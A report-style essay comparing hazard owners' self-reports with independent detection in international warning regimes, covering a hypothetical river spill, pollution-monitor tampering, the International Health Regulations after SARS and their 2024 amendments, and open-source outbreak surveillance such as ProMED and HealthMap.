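# Self-reporting by hazard owners versus independent detection in international warning regimes

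## Hazard owners and the ways a warning reaches the world

An international warning regime is the set of rules, bodies and instruments for warning people in other countries about a hazard that threatens them. Such regimes exist for epidemics, radioactive releases, nuclear tests and the pollution of shared rivers. Many rely on states to report on themselves. Karlas, in *Self-Reporting Compliance in International Institutions*, counts this duty among states' key obligations in international institutions. Information also comes from people and instruments that the reporting party does not control. The same choice of whom to rely on now arises with artificial intelligence, whose developers mostly test their own models for dangerous capabilities.

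In a hypothetical case, a chemical plant stands on a river a few kilometres upstream of a border. One night a valve fails and solvent runs into the water, while a gauge on the storage tank shows the level dropping. Downstream, in the next country, a fish farmer tests the river each morning before letting water into her ponds. At seven o'clock her test comes back positive.

The plant's operator is the *hazard owner*, the party that controls a hazard or the territory where it arises, and so has the best information about it. If the operator telephones the authorities across the border, the call is a *self-report*, a hazard owner's warning about its own hazard. The pond keeper's test is *independent detection*, because she notices the hazard through an instrument that the owner does not control. The *warning regime* here would include the agreement that obliges one country to call the other,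 the office that takes the call, and any sampling stations along the river.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a related term, *early warning system*, which covers forecasting, risk assessment and preparedness as well as monitoring and communication. This is broader than a warning regime as used here, but narrower in one respect, because the definition has warnings communicated by "an official source", which excludes the pond keeper.

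### Four steps in a warning

Before anyone downstream can act on the leak, somebody has to notice it, identify the substance, trace it to a place and a responsible party, and tell the people in danger. The operator can do all of this from the control room, knowing the volume from the gauge, the substance from the inventory, and whose tank it is. The pond keeper starts with only a positive test. She may not know which solvent she has found or whether it is still flowing, and there may be five plants upstream that it could have come from.

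International law asks a hazard's owner for information that outside detection cannot fully provide. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, list the data that a state must send its neighbours under the convention on nuclear accidents. These include the time and exact place, the assumed or established cause, the composition and height of the release, and its predicted behaviour over time. A neighbour with good instruments can work out part of the composition, but the cause and likely course of the accident have to come from someone who can see the plant.

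How much outsiders can detect on their own depends on the hazard. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, applies two tests to treaty violations that also work well for accidents. The first is whether the effect is apparent or latent, and the second is whether victims can identify its source. An exporter who runs into an illegal import barrier sees both the barrier and the government behind it. Fishing crews notice that the catch has shrunk but cannot tell whose boats caused the decline. With secret armament or ozone depletion, potential victims may notice nothing until much later. Dai calls victims who can discern both effect and source "low-cost monitors". Where a regime lacks them, some organisation has to pay for monitoring.

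Dai also distinguishes detecting a violation from publicising it, since different parties often do the two. The pond keeper can detect the solvent, but she has no standing to complain to a foreign state, so her own government must do it for her. But Dai observes that in environmental matters a state wants both to protect its citizens from other countries' breaches and to shelter its own industry from expensive rules. A government with solvent plants on the same river might prefer to raise the matter privately. Where governments will not publicise a violation, Dai expects non-governmental organisations to do so, if anyone does.

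### Independence as a matter of degree

An owner may control some of these steps and have no hold on others. Suppose the plant pays for a sampling station on the far bank, a contractor runs it, and the contractor sends its readings to the plant before anyone else. It would be odd to call that station either independent or not. Four questions, which apply to every case in the chapters that follow, give a better description:

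1. Who holds the instrument?
2. Who sees the raw data?
3. Who can switch it off?
4. Who may publish?

Air pollution offers unusually good evidence on why it matters who controls the measurements, because satellites provide a second reading that is less precise than a ground station's but much harder for local officials to influence. Chinese cities used to run their own monitoring stations, and the central government judged city leaders partly on the results. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the environment ministry formally took the stations out of the cities' control and transferred them to six private firms, which it selected by tender and paid itself.

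The firms running the stations also sold equipment and services to local governments. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that after the reform, the probability that a city gave a contract to the firm running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Once such a contract was in place, the stations' fine-particle readings fell by 6%, according to the *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) slides. Satellite measures did not change. By a rough calculation in the paper, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed these contracts.

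The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a bargain and cities chose when to sign. But contracts rose only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which is hard to explain if the purchases were routine. So it matters who else pays the holder of the instrument, as well as who the holder is.

The power to switch an instrument off can matter as much as the power to falsify its readings. In September 2013 an air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days. The gap included the days when lane closures at the George Washington Bridge, later exposed as political revenge, jammed nearby traffic. Federal investigators blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, do not claim to settle that incident, but they examined 21 pollution alerts in the city between 2007 and 2014.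 On alert days, the share of scheduled readings the monitor delivered fell by 28 percentage points, from an average of 88%. Applying the same test to 1,359 monitors across the United States, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. State and local agencies operate the monitors, and in many states the same agencies forecast the pollution. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled data each quarter.

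A hazard owner who cannot turn a monitor off may still benefit from knowing when it runs. Some American monitors sample the air every sixth day on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite data for sampling and non-sampling days and found significantly dirtier air when the monitors were idle, mainly because cities reduced pollution on sampling days.

The Jersey City case also shows the value of access to raw data. Federal regulators leave missing days out of their averages, which amounts to assuming that the air on those days was typical. Readers who see only the annual average can't tell that days are missing. Mu and colleagues had the daily record, so they could fill the gaps with estimates from other sources. They concluded that fine particles at the suspect monitors would have exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23% of the missing days.

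Hazard owners often keep a say in what is published even when others do the measuring. The nuclear test-ban treaty, published by the CTBTO (the organisation that prepares for the treaty's enforcement), provides for inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion to clarify whether one took place and, as far as possible, to gather facts that might help identify who was responsible. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and to point out data that it considers irrelevant and wants kept inside the organisation's secretariat. The director-general must accommodate its proposals "wherever possible", but the state has no veto, and the report goes to all parties.

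Outsiders also withhold information. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states often keep quiet about violations they know other countries have committed, because disclosure would expose commercial details or the sources and methods of their intelligence services. They propose an international organisation that can receive such material in confidence. This would help a complaint move forward but would not by itself warn the public.

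### Missed events, late warnings and false alarms

A warning regime can go wrong by missing an event altogether, by warning too late, or by raising an alarm when nothing has happened.

Whether a warning is late depends on what the recipient could still have done when it arrived. If solvent takes six hours to reach the ponds, an accurate call in the seventh hour is no use to the pond keeper. Delay can build up at each step, and the remedy depends on the step. A better gauge would help if a morning was lost because nobody looked at the old one, but not if it was lost because the director wanted to consult a lawyer. Independent detection also starts later, because the pond keeper's test can find solvent only once it has arrived, whereas the operator could have called while it was still in the tank.

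Missed events and false alarms trade off against each other, and the two parties will strike the balance differently even if both are honest. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the leak is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm to the person deciding, and *M* the cost to that same person of staying silent about a real leak. It pays to warn when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

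*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a false alarm costs the operator 90,000 euros in lost orders, while a leak it fails to report costs it only 10,000, because most of the damage is downstream. The operator will wait until it is 90% sure of a leak before reporting it. For the pond keeper, a false alarm means a day without fresh water, which costs her about 100 euros, and a missed leak kills fish worth 9,900. She should act when the probability of a leak reaches 1%. When the probability is between 1% and 90%, the two will disagree about whether the same evidence justifies a warning, even if both are honest.

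Independent detection also changes the operator's calculation. If the neighbour's test makes exposure likely and raises the expected cost of silence to 810,000 euros, the operator's threshold for reporting drops to 10%. A second source can therefore improve self-reports even when it isn't the first to warn.

The pond keeper's low threshold also causes false alarms. Suppose her test never misses solvent but gives a false positive on one clean morning in a hundred, and the river carries solvent on one morning in a thousand. Over a thousand mornings she will see about eleven positives, and about ten of them will be false. A detector therefore needs a way to ask the owner about a positive. The World Health Organization can ask a state about an outbreak that others have reported, and under the test-ban treaty a state must answer a request for clarification within 48 hours.

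### Owners that will not report and owners that cannot

When no self-report comes, neighbouring states cannot tell from the silence whether the owner has decided to keep quiet or has not noticed anything. The difference matters in law. The International Law Commission's articles require the state where an emergency begins to notify its neighbours "without delay", and the commentary explains that this means immediately upon learning of the emergency. The duty to notify therefore begins only when the owner learns of the emergency, and an owner that says nothing is in breach from that moment.

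Unable and unwilling owners also need different remedies. An unable owner needs gauges, laboratories and trained staff, and may welcome a warning from a neighbour that detects the hazard first. Equipment does little for an unwilling owner, which already has the information. Getting it to report requires making reporting less harmful to its interests or silence more harmful. Karlas looks beyond bureaucratic capacity to explain how well states meet their reporting duties, a useful corrective to the charitable assumption that states miss reports because they lack staff.

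Hazard owners are often both unable and unwilling to report. If a night watchman knows of a leak but is afraid to wake the director, the company cannot report it because one of its employees is unwilling to. The same can happen between a local official and the national government, and it may have affected how news left Wuhan. An owner can also deliberately avoid learning about a hazard. If the duty to warn begins only when the owner learns of the hazard, the owner can benefit from leaving a gauge broken. The Commission's commentary partly closes this gap by saying that contingency plans should include early warning systems.

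One way to tell whether a monitoring gap is innocent is to look at when it occurs. Instruments that simply fail should fail on clean days and polluted days alike, and Mu and colleagues based their test on this reasoning. The test is not conclusive. Federal officials who saw the results suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for bad air. Gaps that cluster on polluted days justify questioning the agency, and perhaps looking more closely at its maintenance logs.

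How the owner came to own the hazard also matters. The Commission attaches the duty to warn mainly to territory, and the emergencies it covers may have natural or human causes. A state owns an outbreak only in this territorial sense. It did not make the virus, may first hear of it from a provincial hospital, and cannot shut it down by order. A laboratory that engineers a pathogen, or a company that trains an AI model, has created its hazard, has design records, and can usually stop the work. Such an owner has less excuse for not knowing about the hazard. It also has more to lose by being candid, because reporting the hazard means reporting its own conduct.

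The creator of a hazard may not know how dangerous it is. An AI developer can have every file that makes up a model and still not know what the model can do until somebody tests it. When the creator is a private company, the hazard also has two owners, the company and the state where it operates. The Commission's articles, which cover only harm through physical consequences, put the duty to notify on the state, but the state may not know about the hazard until the company reports it.

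## The International Health Regulations and the duty of states to report outbreaks

The first known patient with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new pneumonia, fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. By January several hospitals in the province had clusters of patients, some of them hospital staff. Experts from Beijing joined provincial colleagues to investigate, and late that month Guangdong's health department sent hospitals a report on the disease. Officials in both the province and the capital therefore knew of a contagious pneumonia with no known cause, but neither government told the World Health Organization (WHO).

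Outsiders had incomplete information about the outbreak. In late November, Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a system that scans news reports for signs of outbreaks, picked up Chinese reports of influenza and passed them to the WHO, though these may have concerned ordinary flu. On 10 February 2003 ProMED, an email service on which doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks, published a question from an American doctor who had heard that hospitals in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, had closed and that people were dying. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths to the WHO.

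Down To Earth's *Countries don't report disease outbreaks soon enough* puts the delay in China's report at about a month, which roughly fits a count from the January clusters, but the delay was almost three months from the first known case. Ten days after the report, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. The Chinese government still understated the number of cases in Beijing until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that a single army hospital had more patients than the government admitted to in the whole city. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

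For most of this time China was not breaking the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on telling the WHO about health threats that may cross borders. The version then in force dated from 1969 and required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It also gave the WHO no clear basis for acting on news that a government had not confirmed. States had agreed in 1995 to revise the rules but had made slow progress, and SARS made the work urgent. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted the new text in May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007.

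### From a hospital ward to the WHO

Each of the 197 parties to the Regulations must designate a *National IHR Focal Point*, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Local health workers must report unexpected illness or death immediately. Intermediate-level officials confirm these reports, and national authorities must be able to assess every urgent one within 48 hours. If they find the event notifiable, the focal point has 24 hours to send the WHO the state's official report, called a *notification*. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the Regulations.

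The 24 hours for notifying WHO start only when the assessment ends, and the 48 hours for assessing an urgent report start only when it reaches the national level. Before that, the Regulations require reports to be passed on "immediately" but set no limit in hours. The 48-hour limit is a looser obligation than the 24-hour one because it appears in an annex on the capacities that states must build, although the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* treats it as a plain deadline.

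Annex 2 tells officials how to make the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype must go to the WHO whatever the circumstances. For any other event that might matter internationally, officials work through four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
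4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

An event is notifiable if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. States must always apply the questions to certain diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, and Ebola and other viral haemorrhagic fevers. Events of any cause can be notifiable, including chemical releases and laboratory accidents.

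The fourth question in Annex 2 is whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. A state that expects a trade ban has a motive to keep quiet, but that expectation also counts as one of the two "yes" answers that oblige it to report.

Suppose that a hospital in a border district admits nine people with severe pneumonia in a week. Two die, and a nurse who treated them falls ill. Tests for influenza and SARS are negative. The report reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning. The annex's guidance lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact, and two deaths are a lot for a small district, so the answer to the first question, on impact, is yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because an unknown agent makes the event unusual. Two yes answers are enough to require notification, whatever the risk of spread across the border. A competent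 official could finish the assessment and notify the WHO before lunch on Monday, but the ministry has until nine on Wednesday to finish the assessment and 24 hours after that to notify, so the latest it can notify is nine on Thursday.

Five days earlier, the same outbreak has four patients, no deaths and no laboratory results. Four cases of pneumonia in winter may look ordinary, so an official could honestly answer no to the first two questions, and perhaps to the other two as well, since nobody yet knows whether the illness passes between people. Under the annex, the event is then "not notified at this stage", and the state should reassess it when it knows more. A more anxious colleague might answer yes to two of the questions, and neither official would have broken the rules. They would have applied different thresholds to the same evidence, like the plant operator and the pond keeper on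 the river.

In such cases, a state can consult the WHO under Article 8, telling it about an event it does not have to notify and asking for advice. The WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* describes this consultation as a confidential dialogue, treated in the same way as a notification. A state that has notified must keep sending the WHO what it learns, including laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

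### When the news comes from someone else

Article 9 allows the WHO to use reports from sources other than the state concerned, which is the main lesson the drafters took from SARS. The WHO's staff look for such reports continuously. In an average month, according to Hamblion in *IHR Operational Processes*, they scan about 60,000 pieces of information, find 1,000 relevant signals and identify about 35 new events. The next chapter compares the speed of this informal detection with that of official reporting.

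The WHO also learns of outbreaks from other governments. A state that receives evidence of a health risk outside its own territory, such as an infected traveller arriving at its airport, must tell the WHO within 24 hours "as far as practicable". Reports from whichever country learns of the problem are valuable when an outbreak occurs at sea. In May 2026, according to Rev's transcript *World Health Assembly in Geneva*, the WHO's director-general thanked the United Kingdom for using the IHR to notify the organisation and all other countries of a hantavirus outbreak on a ship.

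The regulations give limited protection to people who pass on information about their own country. The WHO must make the reports it receives available to states, and it may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". The article does not say what counts as justified, so a doctor in Jiang's position would have to trust the WHO to apply the exception.

Before it acts on an outside report, the WHO must consult the state where the event is supposedly happening and try to obtain confirmation through a verification request under Article 10. Within 24 hours the state must send an initial reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has on the event. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, which can include supporting an on-site investigation. The procedure works well when a ministry has missed something that a newspaper noticed, but badly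 when the ministry is hiding the outbreak, because the WHO is then asking the party with the most to lose from answering truthfully.

If a state denies an outbreak and declines help, the WHO may still share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. The WHO must take the first state's views into account but does not need its consent.

### What the WHO may publish

A state that reports an outbreak gets some confidentiality in return. Under Article 11, the WHO may not make information from notifications and consultations generally available to other countries unless the state agrees, the WHO has declared an international emergency, or it has confirmed that the disease has crossed borders. The WHO may also share the information if control measures look unlikely to work, if the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or if the movement of people and goods calls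 for immediate international controls. In these cases it must consult the state first but does not need its consent.

The rule on telling the public is narrower. Once the WHO has shared a state's information with other governments, it may also publish it, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. If no leak or newspaper story has made the outbreak public, the WHO may not warn travellers about it, even after giving the details in confidence to nearly two hundred governments.

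The WHO alerts governments through a password-protected website and the public through its Disease Outbreak News. According to Hamblion's slides, the WHO shows each website entry to the affected country's focal point before posting it, to check its accuracy, and between 10 and 50 people work on each public notice. Of the roughly 35 new events in an average month, about ten reach the governments' website and five reach the public.

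The WHO's strongest warning is a declaration that an event is a *public health emergency of international concern*. Before deciding whether to make one, the director-general consults the state where the event is occurring and a committee of experts, at least one of them nominated by that state. If the director-general and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the question still goes to the committee. The state may present its case there but may not ask for a postponement, and the director-general makes the final decision. Even after a declaration, the WHO can only recommend travel and health measures, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice".

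### How often states answer in time

A WHO (2020) report on events in 2018 gives the fullest figures on verification requests. In the Americas, the WHO sent requests about 36 events. Focal points answered 14 of them (39%) within 24 hours, two within one to two days, and 19 later than that, and left one unanswered. In Europe, 8 of 12 replies (67%) arrived within 24 hours. The report counts a reply as a response only if its information allows an informed assessment of the risk, so a bare acknowledgement would not count.

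With so few requests, the gap between the regions could partly be chance, since a single reply moves the European figure by eight points. The American figure also varied widely, from 52% in 2015 to 28% in 2016 and 34% in 2017. The WHO had no usable records for Africa.

Newer figures cover the whole world. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, relays the WHO's count for 2025, when it sent 255 requests and got an answer to 61% of them within 24 hours. States therefore missed the deadline about four times in ten, eighteen years after the 24-hour rule became binding. Ramakrishnan notes that the WHO did not explain what became of the roughly 100 requests that were answered late or not at all. For 2022, Hamblion gives 66% "in 24-48hrs", which could mean within two days or on the second day. These figures can't show whether states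 have improved since 2018, because the regional and global numbers measure different groups.

The figures do not distinguish states that were unwilling to answer from states that were unable to. Part of the problem is that many focal points do not keep their contact details up to date. The WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) records that only 99 focal points, half of the total, updated their details in 2023, although the Regulations require every state to confirm them each year. But faster contact has not solved the problem. In the Americas, the WHO and the focal points had increasingly used text messages and phone chat since at least 2015, yet more than half of the answers in 2018 still took over two days. The delay probably comes from whoever has to find the facts or approve the reply.

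Reply rates cover only events that the WHO had to ask about. Governments were the first source for most confirmed events in 2018, both in the Americas (50 of 76) and in Europe (28 of 38). Checking showed that 44% of the 1,861 events the WHO logged in the Americas between 2001 and 2018 were not outbreaks or carried no international risk, so publishing before asking governments would have raised many false alarms. Worldwide, about 5% of events over the same period ended as "unverifiable", meaning that the national authorities never supplied the information needed to verify them.

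### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, states proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The changes to reporting and verification were mostly to a few words, and the deadlines for notification and verification and the rule on confidential sources stayed the same.

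Article 8 used to provide that a state "may" keep the WHO advised of events that it need not notify, and now provides that it "should". Article 10 has changed in the same way, so the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries when a state refuses its help and the risk is large enough. Lawyers would not call either provision a duty, since the Regulations use "shall" for duties, but a director-general who shares information over a government's objection can now point to a text that recommends doing so.

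Annex 2 now requires a state to put clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause through the four questions, but the answers can still be no. Former members of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, overstated the change when they welcomed it in Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* (2024) as an obligation to report such clusters. In the border district, if the ministry recognised its first four patients as a cluster of severe disease, it would now have to assess them but could still decide against notifying.

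The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The former panel members recalled that many countries did little after the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and acted only when it used the word "pandemic" on 11 March. A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation in what the text calls a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner.

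States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes, and Ramakrishnan counts 11 rejections and two reservations. The WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, which dates from after December 2025, shows the amended text in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic and Israel were among the states still on an older version. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had longer because they had rejected an earlier amendment on procedure. The new text was due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected it too.

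The United States announced its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services and the State Department claimed that the amended rules would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The amended text does not allow this, since such recommendations remain non-binding. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, concludes that the amendments give the WHO no new powers.

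The rejection leaves the older rules in place, but it is unclear whether they still bind the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026. Article 64 lets countries outside the organisation join the Regulations and withdraw with six months' notice, but it does not address a party that leaves the WHO. If the older rules have lapsed for the United States, it has no IHR duty to notify the WHO of an outbreak on its territory. The WHO could still learn of one from the press or from a country that received an infected traveller.

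### No power to compel or inspect

The WHO cannot force a state to notify, answer a request or admit investigators, and it cannot impose fines. Its experts may assess an outbreak on site only if the government asks for them or accepts an offer. A dispute between two states goes to negotiation, then to the director-general if both agree, and to binding arbitration only if both have accepted that in advance. A dispute between a state and the WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, where the state has allies and a vote. The Independent Panel wanted the WHO to have full authority to investigate outbreak sites, but the member states did not grant it.

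Sovereignty is the usual defence of the WHO's lack of inspection powers, and the Regulations affirm each state's right to make its own health laws. A more practical defence is that the rules bind only the states that stay in. Eleven states rejected a package that gave the WHO no power to inspect, and one of them objected to powers that the text does not contain. A right of entry would probably drive out more states, which would then no longer have a duty to notify the WHO. Inspection might also discourage honest reporting. A health ministry that can now consult the WHO in confidence about four unusual cases of pneumonia might wait longer if the call could bring a foreign team to the hospital. Investigators would also still need local doctors to talk to them and local officials to share records.

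The present rules are weakest where they matter most, when a government refuses outside help. A right of entry for inspectors would mainly affect such governments, since those with nothing to hide will usually accept help. The Independent Panel found that the 2005 Regulations served "to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". The test-ban treaty provides a precedent for inspection, but it has yet to enter into force, which is some evidence that states are reluctant to accept such clauses.

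The disagreement is over whether the early reports gained from a right of entry would outweigh the loss of members and candour. No one has tried it for outbreaks, so the evidence is indirect, but the fate of the modest 2024 package suggests that the losses would be large. The WHO could take the smaller step of publishing how long each government takes to answer verification requests. In 2026 Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked the WHO for more information about requests that went past the 24-hour limit and the reasons for the delays. Naming slow governments would require no inspectors, but those governments would have to tolerate it.

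For now, when a state refuses to cooperate, Article 10 lets the WHO share only the information "available to it". If the state has supplied none, the WHO can share only what doctors, journalists and other countries have found out.

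## ProMED, HealthMap and other detection from open sources

News of an outbreak often appears in a regional paper or on a doctors' mailing list before a health ministry has decided what to report to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Open-source outbreak detection* means finding outbreaks through public sources like these. Four services have done much of this work. The International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), a medical association in Boston, runs ProMED. The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), and researchers at Boston Children's Hospital built HealthMap. The WHO runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS).

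### How a newspaper item becomes an alert

Suppose the local newspaper in the border district with nine pneumonia patients prints a paragraph about the sick nurse while the ministry is still making its assessment.

At ProMED, people handle each report. A reader may send in a link, or a member of the team, which works in more than 24 countries, may find it. A specialist moderator decides whether to post the report and adds a comment on what the symptoms might mean. If the cause is unknown, the post goes out as an undiagnosed disease, perhaps with a request for information from anyone nearby. An American doctor's question about Guangzhou's hospitals in February 2003 was a post of this kind. ProMED doesn't need any government's clearance to post.

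HealthMap's software queries the web every hour in 15 languages, according to *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015). Software and staff then filter and tag the results, and the remaining reports appear on a free public map. In 2012 the informal sources included Google News, the Chinese search engine Baidu, sightings that members of the public sent in by phone, and ProMED. The paragraph about the nurse could therefore reach HealthMap twice, once from the newspaper and once from a ProMED moderator who had read it there.

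GPHIN's software gathers and sorts online news about health hazards in nine languages, and Canadian analysts read the results. Its alerts went to subscribing governments and organisations, including the WHO, but not to the public.

EIOS uses artificial intelligence to scan thousands of public sources a day. More than 125 WHO member states and 30 organisations use it, according to a WHO announcement that allAfrica carried in October 2026. A health ministry can use the same tool as the WHO, and might find a report about one of its own nurses before the WHO asks for verification.

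All four services discard most of what they collect. The WHO scans 60,000 items in an average month. About one in 60 counts as a relevant signal, and about one signal in 29 turns out to be a new event. Many of the discarded items may be accurate, since a single outbreak can produce dozens of stories and most stories about disease concern outbreaks the WHO already knows about.

The steps get stricter because mistakes become more serious. An analyst can open an irrelevant article and dismiss it in a minute, so it makes sense to let many through. A question to a government takes up officials' time on both sides, and a public notice about an outbreak that doesn't exist could drive tourists away from a country. ProMED can publish earlier in this sequence than the WHO because it can label a post as unconfirmed and its readers are mostly professionals who know what the label means.

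### Four figures for the lead over official reports

The usual estimates of how much earlier these services report outbreaks than official sources do come from four papers: *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010); *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012); a study by Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013) of whether the reporting gap for avian flu and H1N1 is related to a country's openness; and the HealthMap paper by Bahk and colleagues.

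| Study | Sample | Comparison | Informal sources' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Outbreaks in the WHO's Disease Outbreak News, 1996–2009 | First informal report against the WHO's public notice | 16 days, as Bahk and colleagues cite it |
| Mondor and colleagues | 266 outbreaks from the same WHO record, 1996–2009 | Outbreaks that non-government sources reported first against those that governments reported first | 10 days (medians of 23 and 33 days from the outbreak's start) |
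| Tsai and colleagues | 322 reports of avian flu and H1N1, 2003 to mid-2009 | ProMED's post against the WHO's notice | 4.09 days (mean) |
| Bahk and colleagues | 111 outbreaks, June to December 2012 | First informal report on HealthMap against the first online notice from any official body | 1.26 days (median) |

The four figures do not form a series, because the papers measured different things, though Bahk and colleagues read them as evidence that official reporting has been catching up. Some catching up did happen, since Mondor and colleagues found that governments cut the time between an outbreak's start and its first public report by about 6% a year, a statistically significant decline.

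The studies differ most in what they count as an official report. Chan's lag of 16 days and Tsai's of four both end with a notice from the WHO, which generally waits for laboratory confirmation and the affected government's consent. A government could therefore have told its own newspapers everything on the first day and still show a long lag. Bahk and colleagues counted any official communication online, including a ministry's Facebook page. In one of their typical examples, the BBC reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent, England, at 11:47 one morning, and the Health Protection Agency reported the same seven at 12:18. In another, a local news site reported an outbreak of Marburg virus in Uganda on 19 October 2012, and the WHO reported it two days later. An unknown part of the fall from Chan's 16 days to Bahk's 1.26 comes from replacing a slow official source with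 faster ones.

Mondor's study found the ten-day gap by comparing how long outbreaks took to become public when a non-government source reported them first and when a government did. It did not compare two reports of the same outbreak. If newspapers tend to break the news of outbreaks in cities and ministries tend to announce the ones in remote provinces, the newspapers will look faster even if they are no quicker on any given outbreak. The gap was also not statistically significant (p = 0.200). When the researchers allowed for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, non-government reports took only about 5% less time, with a confidence interval from 23% less to 18% more. They attributed the lack of significance to the small sample, which may be right, but the adjusted estimate is also small.

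Tsai and colleagues did match reports of the same event. Their mean lead of 4.09 days for ProMED comes from a wide range, from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind, and the gap was under three days in 206 of the 322 pairs. They also left out 101 matched reports that ProMED had taken from the WHO. This is reasonable for comparing separate sources, but it raises the average by removing cases in which ProMED had no lead. Avian flu and H1N1 were also the diseases that every government was watching for in those years, so a lag measured for flu is weak evidence about the lag for cholera.

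Bahk's study has the cleanest design of the four. Informal sources reported first in 70% of the 111 outbreaks, and in 61% the first informal and first official reports contained the same information. In the 22% where the official report contained more, it typically came 6.78 days later. Officials who took longer often added information such as laboratory results or a fuller count. In 20 of the outbreaks, an official body reported at least a day before informal sources.

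People connected with the services took most of these measurements. Chan's co-authors included staff of HealthMap, ProMED and GPHIN, and three of Mondor's worked for ISID, which runs ProMED. Bahk and colleagues came from the hospital programme behind HealthMap, and they compared the times of two sets of reports that HealthMap had collected. Nothing suggests that any of them biased the results, and Mondor and colleagues published a finding that did not particularly favour ProMED. But an outside group would have found it hard to repeat the work. Mondor and colleagues used ProMED's archive because GPHIN had no public archive and HealthMap's did not go back far enough.

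### Faster discovery, slower publication

The largest study, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), measured how quickly outbreaks were discovered and made public, regardless of who reported them first. It added five years to Chan's data, for a total of 347 outbreaks. The median time from an outbreak's start was 20 days to its discovery (the *discovery delay*) and 32 days to its first public report (the *communication delay*). Laboratory confirmation came at 36 days and the WHO's own notice at 49.

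The 12 days between discovery and publication may include time before anyone knew there was an outbreak, so they do not measure how long officials kept quiet. The researchers dated discovery by the earliest event on a list that included a patient's visit to a doctor or hospital. An outbreak could therefore count as discovered when a doctor treated the first patient for ordinary pneumonia.

With that caution, the figures suggest that outbreaks in the least democratic countries were discovered at least as soon as those in the most democratic countries, but became public later. In the least democratic quarter of the sample, the median outbreak took 10 days to discover and 32.5 days to become public, compared with 17 and 23 days in the most democratic quarter. Kluberg and colleagues did not think the pattern across levels of democracy noteworthy, and the two middle groups do not fit it neatly.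 The differences could also reflect which diseases occur where.

Chan and colleagues had estimated that discovery was improving by 7.3% a year and public reporting by 6.2%. With the later years included, the estimates fell to 5.5% and 2.5%. Before the revised International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, but afterwards none did.

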